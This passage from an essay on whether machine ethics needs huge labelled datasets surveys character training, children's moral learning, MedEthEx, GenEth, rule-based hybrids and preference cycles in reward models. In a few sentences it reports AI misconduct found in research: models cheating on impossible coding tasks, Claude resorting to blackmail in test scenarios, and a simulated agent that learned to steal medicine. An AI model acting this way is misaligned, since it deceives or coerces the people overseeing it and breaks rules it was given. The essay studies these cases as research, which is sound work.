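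Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They had a model write realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, along with criteria for judging the answers. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training, using 53 tests that other people or teams had built separately. The new model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

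In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

The researchers also kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits, and the gains disappeared. So the model had improved because of the judgements attached to the moral situations, not merely because it encountered those situations. Pretraining can reduce the number of judgements needed, but someone or something still has to make them.

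Some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more often. It refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and refusals rose much more on the alignment tests. It still did better when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on tests built from real users' conversations.

### Has the demand only moved?

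Defenders of the data-requirement argument can reply that all these methods also depend on a huge pretraining data set, which the small counts of examples don't include. Meta trained the model behind LIMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth as many. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 88 million by age 12, so the model processed around 12,000 times as many words as the child.

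The comparison is a little unfair, because children also see people's faces, feel pain and get told off. But the model needed far more language than a child does to reach a similar level, and children can learn some moral rules from a handful of examples.

This objection to the practical reply is weaker than it looks, though, because the second premise says that nobody could obtain enough *labelled* examples. Pretraining text needs no moral labels and already exists. One pretrained model can also serve thousands of purposes, so a designer who fine-tunes it doesn't have to collect the trillion words again. Using text that people have already written largely solves the problem of collecting enough data, at least for languages that people often write in and situations they often write about.

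Some of the human labelling was also done earlier. Claude wrote the three million tokens of ethical advice, but Anthropic had already trained Claude on human preferences about its answers. A developer without access to such a model would have to get better answers some other way. Using a model to grade examples doesn't necessarily improve the training set either. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples with a scoring model that Anthropic was using to train Claude, and got worse results than with a simple check for good behaviour. They think the scoring model didn't reliably identify good conduct in these scenarios.

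It is harder to say whose judgements the pretraining text contains. Much of it doesn't express anybody's considered moral view. A novelist who writes a convincing speech for a murderer isn't recommending murder, but a network that learns to predict the speech learns something about how to continue it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of the patterns behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. The model seems to learn the character from the stories without adopting it.

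Kutasov and colleagues suspect that something similar caused the blackmail. Claude's earlier safety training had covered mostly ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model may have fallen back on how AI systems behave in science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To counter the portrayal of machines in the pretraining text, the researchers generated documents about the constitution and new stories in which AI characters behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

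Designers could instead choose a population and train the model to match its views. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned models to reproduce the spread of people's survey answers. The models also matched people better on new questions about the same subject, and sometimes on related subjects. But some got worse in unexpected ways, such as losing their ability to write creatively. A small set of answers can therefore change whose opinions a model reflects, but designers have little control over what else changes.

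Written principles give designers more control, but very few people hold that control. The labels behind Delphi came from many crowdworkers, and critics could ask who those people were and how often they disagreed. A constitution may have only a few authors, and every model-written example repeats their choices. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their fifteen traits are only a starting point and that deciding which values advanced AI should have requires public deliberation. If the people who wrote the principles overlooked something, generating another 80,000 examples from the same document is unlikely to reveal it.

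## Can moral rules be learned from a few examples?

Children learn moral rules, sometimes from a single scolding, without the trillion words of text used to pretrain a model. The need for so much data might therefore come from how neural networks learn rather than from morality itself.

### Do children hear too little?

Some philosophers and psychologists, known as nativists, think children hear too little to learn moral distinctions, so part of the structure must be inborn. They borrow this "poverty of the stimulus" argument from linguistics. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the textbook example. A child who hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" could conclude that English speakers form questions by moving the auxiliary verb to the front. But that rule could turn "The boy who can swim will win" into "Can the boy who swim will win?" Nativists argue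 that children come to know the right rule without hearing enough evidence for it.

The legal philosopher John Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality. People distinguish between harm they intend and harm they merely foresee, for instance, though hardly anyone teaches children this. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites a 2008 analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely explained moral rules to young children and mostly just said "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a subtle grasp of rules. Parents also seldom tell children how far a rule extends, such as whether "don't steal" means they must also stop other thieves.

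Like the second premise of the data-requirement argument, this argument is missing an estimate of how much evidence is enough. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* accepts the argument's general form but objects that researchers who think the psychology of norms is innate often haven't considered whether children hear enough to learn it by general-purpose means.

### The size principle

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that ordinary statistical learning can explain such distinctions. They rely on the size principle, under which a learner prefers the narrowest rule that fits the examples, and more strongly with each new example.

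Suppose a child is learning a rule about litter on the bus. The narrow rule forbids dropping wrappers, cans, newspapers or chewing gum, which makes four kinds of case. The wide rule also forbids leaving any of these where someone else dropped it, which makes eight. Her father points out five violations, and in each one somebody drops something. If he picks violations at random, each example has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. The five examples therefore favour the narrow rule by

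(1/4)^5 / (1/8)^5 = 2^5 = 32 to 1.

If the child initially thought the two rules were equally likely, she should now be about 97% confident in the narrow one. She can infer this even though her father never said that leaving other people's litter was fine, because under the wide rule about half his examples should have involved other people's litter, and none did.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. Any of these dice could produce such rolls, but the rolls are (10/6)^12, or about 459, times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

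This weakens the link between the first two premises of the data-requirement argument. A purely statistical learner can need very few examples if it has few candidate rules and uses the fact that some cases never appear in its examples.

Both conditions matter. If the father had picked situations at random and then labelled them, as the PAC bounds assume, the five examples would be equally probable under both rules and the 32 to 1 advantage would disappear. The child would then need to hear about a case of someone leaving another person's litter, though one such case would be enough to tell the two rules apart. She also has to rule out narrower rules. If all five examples involved wrappers and cans, a rule against dropping only those two would be favoured over the narrow rule by another 32 to 1. Taken to its limit, the size principle favours a rule that covers only what the learner has already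 seen. Something else has to make such rules implausible, and a nativist could say that it is inborn.

### Learning what rules are usually like

Experience with other rules may help people learn a new one from a few examples. Many rules are act-based, meaning they forbid intentionally causing an outcome but do not forbid allowing it. In an earlier experiment, people inferred an act-based rule after seeing a single violation. The size principle alone explains this poorly, because one example favours the narrow litter rule by only 2 to 1.

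Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to be act-based because most of the rules they already know are. A learned general expectation like this is called an "overhypothesis". In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules, which forbade only causing an outcome, or three rules that also forbade allowing it. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing as well. In another study, three rules of the second kind changed people's expectations more than one did. In a third, examples of laws that punish accidents made people more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

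These results show that a few examples can shift the expectation, as we'd predict if people had learned it. They don't show that people learned it in childhood, since an inborn expectation could also be adjustable. An overhypothesis is a learned inductive bias and plays much the same role as pretraining.

### Do people follow the size principle?

Partington and colleagues tested this on 480 adults, using an imaginary island inhabited by Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the comment "This is against the rule", and then judged whether others were breaking the rule. The researchers varied the size of the violators' group.

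If we treat the four violations as independent random picks and the group makes up 20% of the island, the evidence for a rule that applies only to that group is 5^4, or 625 to 1.

| Group's share of the island | Odds from the size principle | Judgements limiting the rule to that group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% |

People's judgements moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the odds did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may have a bias towards inclusive rules. However, a single bias shared by everyone couldn't explain these figures, because a bias strong enough to bring odds of 625 to 1 down to 54% would leave less than 1% of participants limiting the rule in the bottom row. Perhaps many participants didn't think of the violations as random picks.

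The researchers also tested 120 children. Those aged seven and eight took the group's size into account, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone. This makes it harder to explain what three-year-olds know by the size principle, although other studies have found that children of three and four reason similarly about people's preferences.

People also need more evidence when there are more rules to learn. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes experiments in which participants worked through 13 dilemmas and learned from the outcomes. They adapted more when weighing costs and benefits led to good outcomes than when following moral rules did, probably because weighing costs and benefits was a single strategy that fit all 13 dilemmas, while the relevant moral rule kept changing.

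May raises a different limit. In Nichols's account, the evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, but adults sometimes go beyond that. May points out that Americans of many ages and religions became more accepting of gay people, partly because friends and relatives they already loved came out. Many noticed an inconsistency in their views and resolved it without needing a new set of labelled violations, so statistical learning from examples can't be all there is to moral learning.

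### A medical principle from four cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have spent years building programs that learn from very few moral labels. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

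MedEthEx considers three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. In the first training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life. Accepting this scores −2 on avoiding harm and trying again scores +2, so the difference is −4. The program learned from four cases:

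| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief of some viral symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy to live a few months longer, because he denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a facial growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

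Swapping the two actions in each case gives four examples of wrong answers. The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every right answer and no wrong one. Here, the rules set minimum values for the differences. Under the rules it found, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of good. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision.

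With three levels of harm, three levels of good, and decisions that are either fully autonomous or not, there are 18 possible cases, and the principle covers all of them. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to assign the two answers to these cases. Four labels can distinguish at most 16 of these assignments, so most of the information must have come from somewhere other than the labels.

Much of the program's ability to judge new cases came from the scoring. If an action is right in one case, it should also be right in any case where it does at least as well on every duty. This assumption settles 12 of the 14 cases that the program didn't train on. In the other two, trying again would prevent harm but do no other good, and the decision isn't fully autonomous. The program's answer in those two cases, that preventing harm is enough reason to try again, was a guess. Anderson and colleagues accept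 such guesses until a case contradicts them.

The four cases also show why the Andersons didn't give each duty a weight. Call the weights *h*, *g* and *a*, all positive. The first case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *g*). The third requires *h* + *g* to be greater than *a*, so 4(*h* + *g*) must be greater than 4*a*. Together they require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible. The contradiction depends on the scores, because a weighted sum could fit all four cases if a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2.

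People therefore made many of the moral judgments before the program started. The duties came from a standard textbook of medical ethics, and the right answers came from two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist. Somebody also had to decide that a refusal based on religious conviction is fully autonomous and that one based on a rumour isn't. Ethicists also wrote the questions that health workers answer when using MedEthEx, which help turn a patient's situation into scores.

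### GenEth and driving

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) let the list of duties grow during training. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features and says which action is better. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program reports a contradiction, which can mean that a feature is missing. The program can't find that feature itself, so the ethicist has to add it, use a finer scale or correct an answer.

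In one example, GenEth used six cases to produce a principle for when a car should take control from its driver. The cases included a driver speeding to hospital and another who hasn't braked for a pedestrian. The principle has five alternative conditions covering five duties. Roughly, the car should stay in its lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

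The principle learned from six cases still has gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and taking control from her would mean steering back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, which is enough to prefer it under one of the principle's conditions. Leaving her alone is better for preventing harm, which is enough to prefer that under another. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. One more labelled case would probably fix this, but someone has to think of that case first.

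To test GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is good evidence that other ethicists accept most of the program's answers, but much weaker evidence for new cases, since only about 11 of the questions were new.

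The Andersons think machines shouldn't decide matters on which ethicists disagree. This keeps the number of examples small, because nobody needs to collect hundreds of judgements to estimate how opinion is divided, but it also limits what the machines can do. According to Keats's *Designing a Moral Machine*, the robot on which they first used the approach in 2010 only had to make sure that elderly people at home took their medicine.

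### Principles from ethics, facts from data

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a hybrid approach that needs no moral labels. Philosophers supply the principles, and machine learning supplies only the facts needed to apply them.

One of their principles, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that you should act on a reason only if you could still do so when everyone with the same reason acted the same way. Kim and colleagues write an action plan as *C*(*a*) ⇒ₐ *A*(*a*), meaning that agent *a* takes the reasons *C* to justify the action *A*. The plan passes if

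◇ₐ*P*(∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)).

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still held and *a* still acted on them.

Suppose an ambulance crew plans to use its siren and lights whenever they would shorten a trip. Researchers can use data to investigate whether sirens would still clear the way if every crew did this on every trip, emergency or not, because the answer depends on how other drivers would react. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, the plan fails and is unethical.

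The same principle can give different answers in different places because the facts differ. In another example, a car could join a busy road without waiting for a gap. This may be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but where they don't, a principle of maximising everyone's welfare rules it out because it is dangerous. A network trained on verdicts from one country would need new moral labels for another, while the hybrid would need only information about how people drive there.

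However, ordinary traffic records don't show what drivers would do if every ambulance misused its siren. A system would have to predict this from surveys or from its knowledge of how people behave, and Pereira doubted that pattern-recognising machines could reason about such hypothetical cases at all.

The designers also have to describe the reasons correctly. A plan to use the siren only when a patient's life is at risk passes easily. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes as justifying the action. They treat the designer of a self-driving ambulance as the agent, because a machine's reasons are whatever its designer wrote. The part of the machine that makes ethical decisions must therefore consist of if–then rules. Kim and colleagues don't assess whether such rules can cope with the complexity of real life.

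### Objections to fixed rules

Another of their cases shows how a fixed principle can go wrong. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. Under Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle, nobody may adopt a plan that they must believe conflicts with other people's ethical plans, unless those people consent. Failing to brake would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the principle rules it out. It allows braking because the second car might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Since braking is the only option left, they don't compare the expected harm. Braking seems right if the likely result is a dented bumper, but the principle would also require it if it were almost certain to kill the driver behind. Most people would want the probabilities to matter.

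A designer could add an exception, but the next unusual case might need another, as with the rule about bus seats. The philosopher Julia Annas argued in 2004 that ethics isn't like a technical manual, which anyone can follow without experience or judgement. Designers also have to choose between moral theories that philosophers have disputed for centuries, or adopt several principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Calculating the consequences of every possible action may take too long.

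When a machine learns moral rules, its designers don't need to foresee every exception. *Resource-rational contractualism* describes people as creating, updating and overriding moral rules, including in new cases. A machine with a fixed list of rules can't do this. Keats describes how the computer scientist Mark Riedl tried to teach such flexibility through stories. Riedl collected simple stories about going to the pharmacy, and his program learned from them to queue, hand over the prescription and pay. It then practised in a simulation and succeeded more than 90% of the time. It also found that it could steal the medicine when the need was urgent and there wasn't enough money.

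Keats compares this to the human ability to break rules for a higher purpose, but a pharmacist might call it a malfunction. The stories don't show which description is right. A designer writing an explicit rule would have had to decide. Explicit rules also make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and explain, which is a good reason to use them where the right answers are fairly uncontroversial. The Andersons' programs have some of the advantages of both explicit rules and learning, because an ethicist can read the learned principle and a new case can change it.

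### What do few examples cost?

Moral learning doesn't always require much data, then. But each way of reducing the number of examples has its own cost.

| Learner | Moral examples | What it needs beforehand | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child using the size principle | About 5 | A few candidate rules, and examples picked from violations | How far one rule extends |
| MedEthEx | 4 | Three duties and a way of scoring them | One medical dilemma with 18 cases |
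| GenEth, driving | 6 | An ethicist who names and scores the features | When a car should take control |
| Hybrid | None | Moral principles, plans with stated reasons, and facts | Plans that someone can write as if–then rules |
| Delphi | 1.4 million | A pretrained language model | Everyday situations in ordinary English |

The programs that learn from the fewest examples receive the morally relevant facts already scored. MedEthEx receives "autonomy: +1", whereas Delphi receives a sentence and has to identify the relevant facts itself. Comparing only the number of labels therefore makes the Andersons' programs look more efficient than they are. A language model could perhaps turn descriptions into these scores, but its mistakes would carry over into the verdicts.

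For a narrow task such as reminding patients to take their medicine, a few days with an ethicist may well be cheaper and safer than a million labels. A machine that has to deal with everything that happens on a bus is harder to build this way. Someone would have to work out the duties involved in giving up a seat, then those involved in fare-dodging, harassment and a passenger who collapses. Moral situations vary as much for the ethicist as for the network, so a version of the second premise applies here too, except that the shortage is of careful analysis rather than labels.

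## Would unlimited examples settle what is right?

Suppose a bus company had as many labelled rides as it wanted, and its network then predicted people's judgements about new rides perfectly. The company would know what share of people would condemn any act on any bus. That knowledge belongs to descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right. It isn't obvious that the company would have learned anything about what *is* right, which is the subject of normative ethics.

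### From "is" to "ought"

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone. For the bus company, the inference would be:

1. 80% of people judge that staying seated on this ride is wrong.
2. Therefore, staying seated on this ride is wrong.

The inference from "80% of people judge this act wrong" to "this act is wrong" is invalid without a further premise, such as "whatever most people judge to be wrong is wrong". Another million labels would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't support that premise. Asking people whether majority opinion settles what is right would only show what percentage of them think it does.

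Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, applies Hume's point to machines that learn. Everything such a machine knows about morality comes from facts about its surroundings, so he concludes that its apparent moral judgements have no proper grounding. He considers the reply that a machine might discover moral standards in the world itself, since natural law theories base morality on the nature of the world or of human beings. But there are several such theories, and Boyles sees no way for the machine to justify choosing one. Critics also accuse these theories of making the inference that Hume ruled out.

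The logical point is sound, but Boyles takes it too far. When a rater labels a ride "wrong", the label is a fact about the rater, but the rater is also making a moral claim. People often accept moral claims from someone whose judgement they trust, and designers could treat labels the same way if they had a reason to trust the raters.

More data cannot correct a moral mistake that the raters share. A network that predicts their judgments perfectly will repeat the mistake, and a test on held-back examples will count each repetition as a correct answer. Designers who train a network on radiologists' readings of scans can check some of the readings against biopsies, but there is no comparable test for moral judgments.

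According to the REINS post, the biggest mistake in Mitra's proposal is probably the assumption that morality is what all the examples in a huge set have in common. With enough varied examples, accidental common features would drop out, since some wrong acts involve a walking stick and others don't. But the examples labelled "wrong" would still have in common that raters condemned them. If condemnation is what makes an act wrong, Mitra's method could work. But if people condemn an act because it hurts someone, their condemnation is only fallible evidence that the act is wrong. No quantity of labels could test Mitra's assumption that people carry a perfect moral system within them.

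### Who gets to label the examples?

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, ask whether a survey like the Moral Machine should include sadists. Most designers would want to leave them out, but to do so they must already be able to identify sadists and have a reason to discount their views. So they are using an ethical standard before they collect any labels. Designers who correct a survey because the population is prejudiced also rely on a view of right and wrong that didn't come from the survey.

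Less extreme choices also matter. Suppose 33 of 60 adults and 8 of 40 teenagers say that a tired schoolgirl does wrong by keeping her seat while a healthy adult stands. A network trained on the adults' answers will learn that a 55% majority condemns her, while one trained on everyone's answers will learn that only 41% do. Larger samples would make both figures more accurate, but they can't show whether teenagers' judgments should count.

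Boyles draws on an analysis by Seth Baum, who divides the problem into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what they value, for example from their votes or purchases) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Baum's hard cases for standing include children, animals and antisocial psychopaths. Designers have to settle all three questions, and each choice can change the verdict. Stenseke raised the same kind of difficulty about justifying a learner's moral assumptions.

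The circularity does not always undermine the method. Someone can choose a good doctor without knowing much medicine, partly by checking the doctor's opinion on a few easy cases. Designers could likewise exclude raters who approve of torturing people for fun, then use the remaining raters' judgements on harder questions. The method becomes suspect when designers also exclude raters for disagreeing with them about the hard questions.

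### When the majority contradicts itself

Suppose a bus has one free seat and three passengers need it. The raters split into three equal groups, and each group ranks the passengers in a different order of priority.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Elderly woman | Man with a broken ankle | Pregnant woman |
| Group 2 | Man with a broken ankle | Pregnant woman | Elderly woman |
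| Group 3 | Pregnant woman | Elderly woman | Man with a broken ankle |

Groups 1 and 3 put the elderly woman ahead of the man. Groups 1 and 2 put the man ahead of the pregnant woman. Groups 2 and 3 put the pregnant woman ahead of the elderly woman. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, but together they form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it arises even though every rater is consistent.

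*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for the reward scores that designers use to train chatbots. A score that followed the majority would have to be higher for the elderly woman than for the man, higher for the man than for the pregnant woman, and higher for the pregnant woman than for the elderly woman, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a score can match all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle.

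Training will still produce scores, and which passenger scores highest can depend on which pairs the designers happened to ask about. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about cycles in general. In the bus example, suppose the designers collect unlimited comparisons of the elderly woman with the man and of the man with the pregnant woman, but none of the two women. Under the usual formula, a two-thirds preference means a score difference of ln 2, or 0.69. The elderly woman therefore scores 1.39 above the pregnant woman, and the model predicts that 80% of raters would choose her over the pregnant woman, when only a third would. If the designers had left out a different pair, a different passenger would have come first.

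When Liu and colleagues treated every possible division of raters among the six rankings of three options as equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that, if raters rank responses partly at random, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of possible responses grows. In their model, if some responses are more popular than others, these cycles come from having a limited number of raters, so the bus company could eventually remove them by keeping its list of responses fixed and adding raters. Adding raters would never remove the cycle in the table, because it comes from a real disagreement between groups.

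Even without a cycle, the method of combining labels can change the outcome. Suppose five raters compare the elderly woman with the man who has a broken ankle, and three of them choose her. A man with heavy shopping then joins the queue. The three who favour the elderly woman rank the injured man second and the shopper last. The other two rank the injured man first, the shopper second and the elderly woman last. She still has a majority against each rival. But if the designers collect every rater's choice for every pair, she wins 6 of her 10 comparisons and the injured man wins 7 of his, because all five raters prefer him to the shopper. Standard training therefore gives the injured man the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that adding an option can change the winner under this kind of training, even when the majority's view of the original two hasn't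 changed.

Liu and colleagues discuss an alternative called Nash learning, in which designers model each pairwise preference directly and train two models, each to produce answers that people will prefer to the other's. With the three groups in the table, the ideal result is to choose each passenger a third of the time. But if one answer beats every other, the model gives only that answer. In one of their examples, just 51% to 53% of people prefer the winning answer in each comparison, yet the model never gives the answers that the large minorities prefer.

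A lottery seems a fair way to allocate a seat among three people who all need it, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to help a passenger who has collapsed. So designers can't choose a method for combining labels on mathematical grounds alone, and they can't derive one from the labels either.

### A network from 1800

Sparrow uses slavery to show that a majority can be wrong about ethics. A network trained in 1800 on moral judgements from slaveholding societies would presumably have learned to predict that most of the people who made them found slavery acceptable. More examples from the same people would have strengthened that prediction.

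The result would have depended on who supplied the examples. Enslaved people had good reason to answer differently, and abolitionists were already campaigning. But enslaved people left far fewer written records than their owners. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a similar warning from a workshop on language models trained on old texts. Such models reflect which texts survived in archives and were later digitised, so they can reproduce the hierarchies of the period.

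These models provide a partial test of the thought experiment. Göttlich and colleagues trained one, Ranke-4B, only on texts from before fixed cut-off dates, and say that models of this kind reproduce the moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models told to imitate it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. But that prompt named the topic, and the larger model continued a neutral opening with an ordinary birth notice. These examples show that a prompt can draw out old prejudices, but not how often those prejudices would affect an ordinary verdict. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930,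 and asks people to predict its moral verdicts and the reasons it gives.

One possible solution is to use examples from many periods. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st to represent the people of that time. They set three tasks for methods of training an AI system: to keep up with changing values, to predict later values from earlier ones, and to interact with people without holding back their moral progress. They worry about "value lock-in", in which widely used AI systems reinforce current beliefs and make mistaken ones harder to change.

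Records of how opinion changed contain information that a snapshot doesn't. A learner could detect that condemnation of slavery was rising and predict that it would continue. But the prediction task gives higher marks for values closer to those of later centuries, so its designers have to supply another moral premise, that later values are better. That holds for slavery, but a society can also become more cruel. The historical models also have a practical weakness. Qiu and colleagues built them from modern language models, and Göttlich and colleagues point out that such models can't forget what they learned from modern text.

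### Didn't the abolitionists learn from their society too?

Defenders of the learning approach can reply that the critics of slavery also grew up in societies that practised it, and had no examples labelled by later moral standards. If people can learn their society's morality and then find fault with it, learning from that society does not by itself prevent a machine from doing the same.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Many critics of slavery probably started from beliefs their neighbours shared, such as that kidnapping is wrong, and asked why kidnapping an African should be any different. Others listened to people who had been enslaved. If a network were trained on enough text from 1800, its training data would have included the same beliefs and some of the same testimony.

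The difference is that training preserves the inconsistency. Suppose that 80% of raters in 1800 condemn kidnapping and selling an Englishman, but only 20% condemn doing the same to an African. A network that treated the victims alike and output 0.8 for both cases would have a loss of 1.33 on the second, compared with 0.50 for one that output 0.2, so training would push it back towards the double standard. The abolitionist's answer counts as an error, and more labels from the same raters would only reinforce the double standard.

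Designers could change the objective, and the hybrid version of Delphi already looks for verdicts that contradict each other as little as possible. But consistency alone doesn't determine which verdict should change, since a network could also become consistent by accepting both kidnappings. People who rejected slavery had to see that the victim's suffering mattered and that the excuses for ignoring it were bad. The slavery example doesn't settle whether a machine can recognise a bad excuse, which is a separate question from whether it learned from a prejudiced society.

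### Could a machine be moral at all?

Sparrow's main argument would apply even to a network trained on flawless judgements. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If treatment stops, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another decade in poorer health. Adam consults an app that was trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists and accurately reproduces what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

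Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly, and contrasts him with a man who uses an app to work out mortgage payments and another who trusts a good garage to repair his car. Anyone competent could do the sum or find the fault, so it makes sense to hand the problem over. But Adam's dilemma belongs to him, and if he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision and not for the app's calculations. Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, adds that the weight of moral advice depends on the life of the person giving it. A machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so at best it offers "a shallow simulacrum of ethics". He concludes that no collection of ethical claims, whether from textbooks or surveys, could teach a machine to be ethical.

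Most people would probably share his reaction to Adam. But the example is a grave family decision, and it matters partly that a son makes it himself. If a machine tells a passenger that the woman beside him is about to faint and needs his seat, he doesn't need to know whether the machine can feel remorse. Sparrow accepts that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that designers can build machines that treat people with more or less respect. His argument therefore allows for a machine that acts rightly without being a moral agent. The designers or users would still be responsible, however, and Sparrow thinks this can be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high.

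Génova and colleagues object to the method of learning, which they compare to learning chess by copying grandmasters. A program could do this without any concept of checkmate, as long as somebody supplied good games to copy. A program can also learn to grade school essays by adjusting its formula until its marks match those of expert teachers, though nobody has defined literary quality. The technique works equally well if raters only say which of two essays is better, or which of two actions is more ethical.

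However, we can identify chess grandmasters by their wins, while in ethics we'd have to identify the people worth copying by their moral judgement. The Moral Machine mostly avoided this difficulty by asking everybody, and Génova and colleagues argue that it therefore reflects social customs rather than ethics. They expect parents would be outraged if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority. In their view, one action is better than another if it is more reasonable and well-meant, regardless of how many people do it.

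They also object to closed dilemmas. A survey that asks whom a car should hit will never produce the answer that engineers should find a way to hit nobody. On the bus, raters who may only choose between two passengers can't suggest that they take turns in the seat. Even unlimited labels would not add the options that the designers left out. This criticism is fair to surveys but less fair to language models, which learn from text in which people propose new options.

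### Where these objections matter less

Many ordinary cases involve hardly any disagreement. If adults, teenagers and every other group overwhelmingly agree that a passenger who can stand should give his seat to someone about to faint, it makes little difference which group the designers ask or how they combine the answers. Majority preferences also can't form a cycle when there are only two options. Wide agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right, since slavery was once widely accepted, but it is more reassuring when the people a practice burdens are among those who agree.

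A machine with a limited job may not need the whole truth about morality either. The bus company could decide that its machine should follow what passengers would think after hearing the facts and listening to each other. That decision supplies the missing "ought", and people can hold the company to account for it. The machine would then only need to predict considered judgements. These take more work to collect than quick verdicts, because raters need time, information and a chance to change their minds, but the target is clear. The same approach would be much harder to defend for a machine that decides who receives an organ.

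Designers can also train a model on arguments. A collection of verdicts from 1800 would record only that most raters accepted slavery, while a library from that year would include pamphlets explaining why they were wrong. A model trained on both can predict the majority's verdict correctly and still set out the case against it. Talat and colleagues want ethics to develop through debate and dissent, and a model could at least supply objections for people to consider. But the library would also contain defences of slavery, so someone still has to judge which arguments are better.

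### Would the same objections rule out teaching children?

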